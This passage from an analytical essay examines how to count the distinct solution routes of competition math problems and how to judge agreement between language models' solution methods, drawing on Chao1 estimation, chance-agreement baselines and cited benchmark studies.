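| Combinatorics | 11 | 32 | 20 | 74.4% |
| Geometry | 15 | 38 | 7 | 71.7% |
| All | 42 | 175 | 50 | 80.6% |

The last column reflects the models more than the archive. The models recovered nearly every recorded algebra route but missed more than a quarter of the recorded geometry routes. The routes that only models found show where the archive is incomplete, and most of these routes are in combinatorics and probability.

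These counts also give a rough estimate of how many routes neither people nor models found. The models recovered 80.6% of the routes people had recorded. If they were equally good at finding the routes people had missed, the 50 new ones would be 80.6% of about 62, leaving about 12 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because models learn from people's solutions and are likely to miss many of the same routes.

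The record of routes deserves the most suspicion when it lists only one for a problem. The set has 13 such problems, and the models found 15 new routes across eight of them. That is more than twice as many new routes per problem as they found for the other 67. An evaluator who had excluded those eight problems for offering no choice of route would have been wrong, at least by the coders' standards.

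Even a textbook method can be missing from the list. For the coin-toss problem from the 2016 AMC 12A, which asks for the probability of reaching 4 within eight steps, Yang and colleagues recorded four human routes. None of them uses the reflection principle, a standard tool for random walks. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it. Take any path that touches 4 but ends below it, and reverse every step after the first touch. The new path ends as far above 4 as the old one ended below. The number of paths that reach 4 is therefore twice the number that end above 4, plus the number that end exactly there:

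2 × (1 + 8) + 28 = 46.

There are 256 possible paths, so the probability is 23/128.

Petrov and colleagues found larger gaps on their harder problems. On average, 24% of a model's correct solutions fell outside every human group, with a range of 14% to 32% across models. Conversely, 31% of the human solutions matched no model's solution. Matches were less common in some areas, including number theory, where 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's correct solutions fell outside every human group. Petrov and colleagues say models often use obscure techniques from the literature in this area, and they warn that their collection of human solutions isn't exhaustive.

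When two models' solutions to an item both match none of the reference routes, they may still use different methods, so an evaluator has to compare them with each other before counting them as agreement. If two models each had 24% of their solutions unmatched, independently of each other, both would be unmatched on about 6% of items. The overlap would be larger if the gaps in the reference routes were concentrated in certain problems, which seems likely.

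### Estimating the routes nobody has posted

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch a sample of insects and want to know how many species live in the forest. One common answer is Chao1, an estimate named after the statistician Anne Chao. It relies on the idea that a sample with many species seen only once has probably missed others. For routes, let S be the number observed, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Then

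estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂).

Suppose a forum thread has twelve solutions, and a reader sorts them into four routes with 6, 4, 1 and 1 solutions. No route appears exactly twice, so this formula would divide by zero. Statisticians use a corrected version in such cases:

S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 4 + (2 × 1) / (2 × 1) = 5.

The Chao1 estimate is one missing route. Chao1 tends to give a lower bound, so it is safer to read this as at least one.

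With so few solutions, a single grouping decision can change the estimate substantially. If the reader split one of the six matching solutions into its own route, the counts would be 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the estimate would rise to 8. If the reader merged the two routes seen once, the counts would be 6, 4 and 2, and the estimate would be 3, with no routes missing.

A more basic difficulty is that Chao1 assumes each solution is an independent draw from the same pool, but posted solutions aren't independent. A user who sees six solutions by one route has little reason to add a seventh, so the thread undercounts common routes. If editors turned the same thread into a wiki page and deleted every repeat, the counts would become 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the estimate would rise from 5 to 10 even though the problem was the same. On a well-edited page, Chao1 therefore mostly reflects how thoroughly the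 editors removed repeats.

People who post solutions can also bias the estimate downwards because, as Ye and colleagues observe, they often build on earlier posts. A reader who would have found a rare route on their own may instead improve a familiar one, which makes the list look more complete than it is.

The estimate makes more sense when solvers can't see each other's work. A curator could use it on solutions from paid competitors, or on separate attempts by one model. For a model, it would estimate how many routes that model would eventually produce under the same prompt, which may be far fewer than the problem allows.

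Lee and colleagues use a formula that avoids guessing about unseen routes. They calculate how many routes one would expect to find in a random selection of N solutions out of M. If nᵢ solutions use route i, the expected number is

Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the thread with twelve solutions, a random six would almost certainly include the most common route. They would include the second with a probability of 97%, and each of the other two with a probability of 50%. The sum is 2.97. A shorter thread with six solutions and three routes is therefore about as varied as this one, even though it has one route fewer. A curator can use the formula to avoid favouring problems that simply attracted more posts.

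### Default routes and reachable routes

A model may be unable to carry out some routes on the reference list, and may almost never take others that it can carry out. To interpret agreement between models, an evaluator needs to know each model's default route and its reachable routes, meaning those it can carry out when told to.

Petrov and colleagues' rankings show that a model's variety across separate attempts can differ greatly from its ability to follow a requested technique. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked first of thirteen for variety but ninth for following requests. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked tenth for variety and first for following requests. Someone who saw only their default behaviour would think GPT-5.6 Sol was the less flexible model.

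Asking for several methods in one reply raised the average number of methods per problem to 2.39 and almost completely reordered the models. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The new order closely matched the models' ranking on following a requested technique, with a correlation of 0.90. Variety across ordinary attempts is therefore weak evidence of which routes a model could take.

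Asking a model for several methods lowered accuracy by a median of 11 points in Petrov and colleagues' tests. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 solved eight problems when asked for one solution but not when asked for several, and the reverse happened on one problem. Its accuracy in geometry fell from 100% to 75% when it was asked for several. A model that leaves a route out of a long list, or makes a mistake in it, might still manage that route if asked for it alone.

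A single run also misses routes. Yang and colleagues repeated their request twice more on 20 problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered 28 of the 55 reference routes after one run, 36 after two and 38 after three. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 35 to 37 to 39. For all four models together, including new routes, the total rose from 144 to 167 to 177.

Those totals are the sum of the four models' separate counts, so a route that all four found counts four times. Yang and colleagues describe them as a union of distinct routes, but if 177 were the number of distinct routes, at least 122 would lie outside the reference list, and the models found only 50 such routes on all 80 problems. The totals still help an evaluator judge how many runs are needed. The first rerun added 23 to the total and the second added 10, which suggests that one run is too few and that gains fall quickly after the second or third.

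Lee and colleagues found that extra routes help a model much less when it can't carry them out. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B, one on responses that solved each problem by three different approaches and the other on responses that presented a single approach in three formats. The copies did about equally well when asked for one solution. When they gave several solutions in one response, the copy trained on different approaches was 11.7 points more accurate on problems whose alternative approaches Qwen3-4B could carry out.

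The researchers then found 30 problems on which GPT-5.4-mini could carry out at least three approaches but the smaller Qwen3-4B could not. The gain on these problems was only 3.5 points, and its 95% interval included zero. The problems may also have been harder in other ways, so having fewer usable approaches might not explain the whole difference. But the result is a good reason not to assume that every model can carry out all three of an item's reference routes.

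### Cueing a model towards another answer

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested the difference between preference and ability more directly. Their puzzles have several correct answers, so the study compares different answers rather than different routes to the same answer. In one set, the model must match five objects with five values, and a list of forbidden matches leaves exactly two, four or six valid arrangements. The model solves each puzzle 32 times, and the arrangement it gives most often is its default. The researchers then add facts that rule out all but one arrangement and check whether the model finds it.

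On puzzles with six answers, the three models studied most closely gave their least common answer in only 4% to 10% of free attempts. They were clearly able to find these rarer answers, though. When the added facts singled out one answer, the models found it 95% to 100% of the time, however rarely they had chosen it before.

The added facts also make the puzzle easier, so success doesn't prove that the model considered that answer when it was free to choose. Telling a model to use generating functions on the cube problem has a similar flaw, because the instruction supplies an idea the model would otherwise have to think of. The model may be able to carry out that route but be very unlikely to find it on its own.

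A curator can come closer to Hou and Tang's test by altering a problem so that the default route fails, as in the cube problem with two cubes left over. A model that solves the altered problem must have another route available, even though nobody named one. If the model normally uses the bijection on the original problem, it does so by preference and not because it can't use another route.

Recording how often a model succeeds with a route is also better than marking the route as reachable or not. Lee and colleagues' filter accepts a plan if at least one of eight attempts reaches the right answer. A route that works only 5% of the time would pass about a third of the time, though few people would call it a real alternative.

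### When models share a default

Hou and Tang also compared the defaults of six open-weight models. Across the 15 pairs, the two models had the same default on 63% to 91% of the matching puzzles. If one model in each pair had chosen evenly among the valid answers, the figure would have been about 30%. On a second set, made from logic puzzles in ordinary language, the defaults were the same 66% to 95% of the time, compared with the 39% expected from even choice.

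When models agree on a matching puzzle, they can't be converging on a better answer, because every valid arrangement is equally correct. They are also unlikely to be remembering the same published solution, because the researchers constructed these puzzles themselves.

Much of the agreement seems to come from the order in which models search. Their answers often looked as though they had started with the object that had the fewest possible values, then tried the values in the order the prompt listed them. On 192 new presentations of puzzles, this rule predicted a model's most common answer 63% to 69% of the time, compared with about 21% for a random guess. Reversing the order of the values raised the share of answers that matched the newly predicted arrangement by 42 to 49 percentage points.

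So two models can agree because the same wording leads them to take the same route. This could also happen on competition problems. The original cube problem ends with the remark "(One cube will be left out.)", and both of its reference routes use the spare cube. An evaluator could delete the remark, or list the colours in another order, and run the models again. If they agreed less often, the wording would account for part of their agreement.

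Changing the wording may vary a model's answers more than asking it to be unpredictable. In Hou and Tang's matching puzzles, shuffling the presentation made the answers much more varied, while telling the models to choose a valid answer at random had almost no effect. The authors didn't test routes, and the choice of mathematical method may be less sensitive to wording than the choice among equally good arrangements. On a calendar task, where most models favoured the earliest possible time, shuffling the participants, days and busy periods didn't help. Listing the candidate times in random order did broaden the answers, but four of the six models then lost too many valid answers by the authors' standard.

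Three different search procedures led to the same arrangement on 41 of the 48 puzzles in their second set, so models that give the same answer may have found it in different ways. Comparing routes reveals more than comparing answers, but two models that write the same route may still have reached it differently, since a written solution can leave out false starts.

### How often two solvers would agree by chance

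Suppose that 70% of solvers use one route to a problem, 20% use a second and 10% use a third. If two solvers choose independently, the probability that both use the first is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. For the second it is 0.04, and for the third 0.01. They can agree in any of these ways, so their chance agreement is

0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

If pᵢ is the share of solvers who use route i, chance agreement is Σ pᵢ². With three equally popular routes, chance agreement is 0.33. A problem with one very popular route produces a lot of agreement even among solvers who have nothing else in common.

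Two models that agree on 75% of items would be 21 points above the first figure (54%) and 42 points above the second (33%). Cohen's kappa would be about 0.46 using the first figure and 0.63 using the second. This difference comes entirely from the assumption about other solvers, since the models' behavior is the same in both cases.

The shares have to come from somewhere other than the two models. Suppose one model uses the bijection in 90% of its attempts at the cube problem and the other in 80%, and both otherwise use casework. Their separate attempts are independent, so in the long run they will agree

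0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the time. If the evaluator calculated chance agreement from the models' own shares on this problem, it would also be 74%, and there could never be any excess. Comparing the models with people is more informative. If people split evenly between the two routes, they agree half the time, and the extra 24 points show that both models lean towards the same route more strongly than people do.

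The baseline for chance agreement also depends on which routes the models can carry out. In the earlier example, the shares were 70%, 20% and 10%. If neither model can carry out the third route, but they otherwise choose as people do, their shares become 7/9 and 2/9, and their chance agreement rises from 0.54 to 0.65. An evaluator who still used 0.54 would find 11 points of excess agreement, all of it because neither model could carry out the third route.

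### Why posts are a poor guide to people's choices

An archive seems to offer people's shares for free, because one can count how many posted solutions use each route. In the thread with 6, 4, 1 and 1 solutions, squaring the shares and adding them gives 0.375. But this calculation lets each post agree with itself. The probability that two different posts share a route is

(6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (12 × 11) = 0.32.

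On the tidied wiki page, with one solution per route, that probability would be zero, even though two people solving the problem independently can use the same method.

The posting habits that distort Chao1 also distort these shares. People who solved the problem in the obvious way usually have nothing to add, so they are less likely to post than people who found a clever alternative. Post counts therefore tend to understate the popular routes, which makes chance agreement look too low and two models seem more alike than they are.

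Official records can't show which solution routes contestants used in most American contests, because AMC and AIME contestants submit only answers. Olympiad graders read full solutions, and their notes could be very useful if organisers agreed to count the routes.

Otherwise, an evaluator would have to recruit solvers who can't see one another's work. If ten people solved each of 40 items, and the solvers of a typical item split 70%, 20% and 10% among three routes, the estimate of average chance agreement would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. That is accurate enough to detect agreement well above chance, but it requires 400 written solutions. Estimates for individual items would be much less precise, since even 100 solvers per item would leave a margin of about 10 points.

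### What agreement above chance leaves open

Two models that agree more often than people do may have learned from the same published solutions. They may also be better than most people at spotting the most efficient method. Strong human competitors might agree just as often, so it would help to also measure what share of them take each route.

Some items separate these explanations better than others. For the triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15, for example, Pythagoras's theorem gives a shorter solution than the standard length formula. If two models kept using the formula, efficiency would be a poor explanation. Their training data might have included similar problems solved that way, or both models might tend to apply a general formula rather than look for special features of the triangle. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to control the models' training data.

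Ye and colleagues made an early comparison of different models' solutions in 2024. They took 17 prompts, each containing a problem and one or more known solutions, for which eight general-purpose models had each produced a new solution. They then used a language model to judge whether each pair of models had produced similar solutions. The share of prompts with similar solutions ranged from 6% for Llama-3-70B and Yi-1.5-34B to 47% for Mixtral-8x22B paired with either GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus.

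Those percentages correspond to one prompt and eight prompts out of 17. The higher figure has a margin of error of about 24 points, and picking the most and least similar of 28 pairs exaggerates how much the pairs differ. The models had also been told to avoid the known solutions, so the comparison leaves out the routes they would normally take. Ye and colleagues did not estimate how often models would agree by chance. Their results suggest that models can find different alternatives when told to, but provide little evidence about whether models share default routes.

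Yang and colleagues' more recent results allow another comparison, which their paper doesn't make. Each of the four models missed between 31% and 54% of the 217 reference routes. If those misses had been independent, all four would have missed about 6 routes in common, but they all missed 42, so the models tended to miss the same routes.

That overlap may arise because some routes are obscure. Four people working separately would probably overlook many of the same ones. The reference list may also separate routes that few solvers would distinguish, such as using Hensel's lemma and lifting a solution directly. The right comparison would be with four people who each found about as many routes as the models did.

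Hou and Tang cite a study by Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) that compared models with people on puzzles with three to eight solutions. The models gave less varied solutions than people did and resembled one another more. This supports the suspicion that models share preferences, although the study again concerns answers, not routes.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the internal activity of language models on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. On school mathematics, the models were more alike on problems that most of them solved (0.89) than on problems that few solved (0.76). The reverse held for science questions and questions about common misconceptions. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, which would force successful models to resemble each other, but they acknowledge that this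 explanation needs a separate test.

High similarity between models is hard to interpret. In a control experiment, models with random weights, which couldn't reason at all, scored 0.86 when compared with each other, while trained models scored 0.61. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the way these systems are built. For now, comparing written solutions is a more direct way to study routes, though they may not show everything a model did.

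### What an item record should hold

The notes that Yang and colleagues keep on each reference route are enough to label a model's solution. To interpret agreement between models, an evaluator also needs evidence about whether the list of routes is complete, which routes each model could reach, and which routes people choose. The table uses the cube problem to show what a fuller record could contain.

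| Part of the record | What it holds | Cube problem |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Source, date, statement, answer, area and permission to reprint | 2019 AMC 10A, Problem 17; answer 1260; combinatorics |
| Reference routes | Decisive step, one complete checked solution and equivalent methods for each route | Bijection; casework by the colour of the spare cube |
| Scope | The part of a solution that determines its route | The whole count |
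| Disputed solutions | Full text and each reader's verdict | GPT-5.4's inclusion-exclusion |
| Completeness | Number of solutions read, number per route, and whether the writers saw each other's work | Two written solutions on the wiki, one per route; too few for an estimate |
| People's shares | Routes chosen by independent solvers, and how the evaluator recruited them | Needs new solvers; the wiki's even split is no guide |
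| Model defaults | Exact model version, training cutoff, prompt, settings and number of attempts per route | Repeated attempts with the original wording and with the remark about the spare cube removed |
| Model reach | Success rate when asked for each route, and on altered versions | Requests for the bijection and for casework; the version with two cubes left over |
| Changes | Date and reason for every change to the routes | Any later decision to treat inclusion-exclusion as a third route |

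Measuring which route a model uses by default on a single item will take more attempts than most evaluators now make. If a model uses the bijection in 14 of 20 attempts, its estimated share is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Averages over many items are much more precise, so 20 attempts per item may be enough to compare two models across a whole set.

Evaluators should keep every model's full solutions as well as the labels. If a later reader splits a route in two, the evaluator can relabel the solutions without rerunning the models, which may be impossible once a developer has withdrawn an old version.

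With these records, an evaluator can limit the main comparison to items on which both models can carry out at least two of the same routes. On the remaining items, the models may agree because neither had an alternative, or differ because one couldn't carry out the route the other used.
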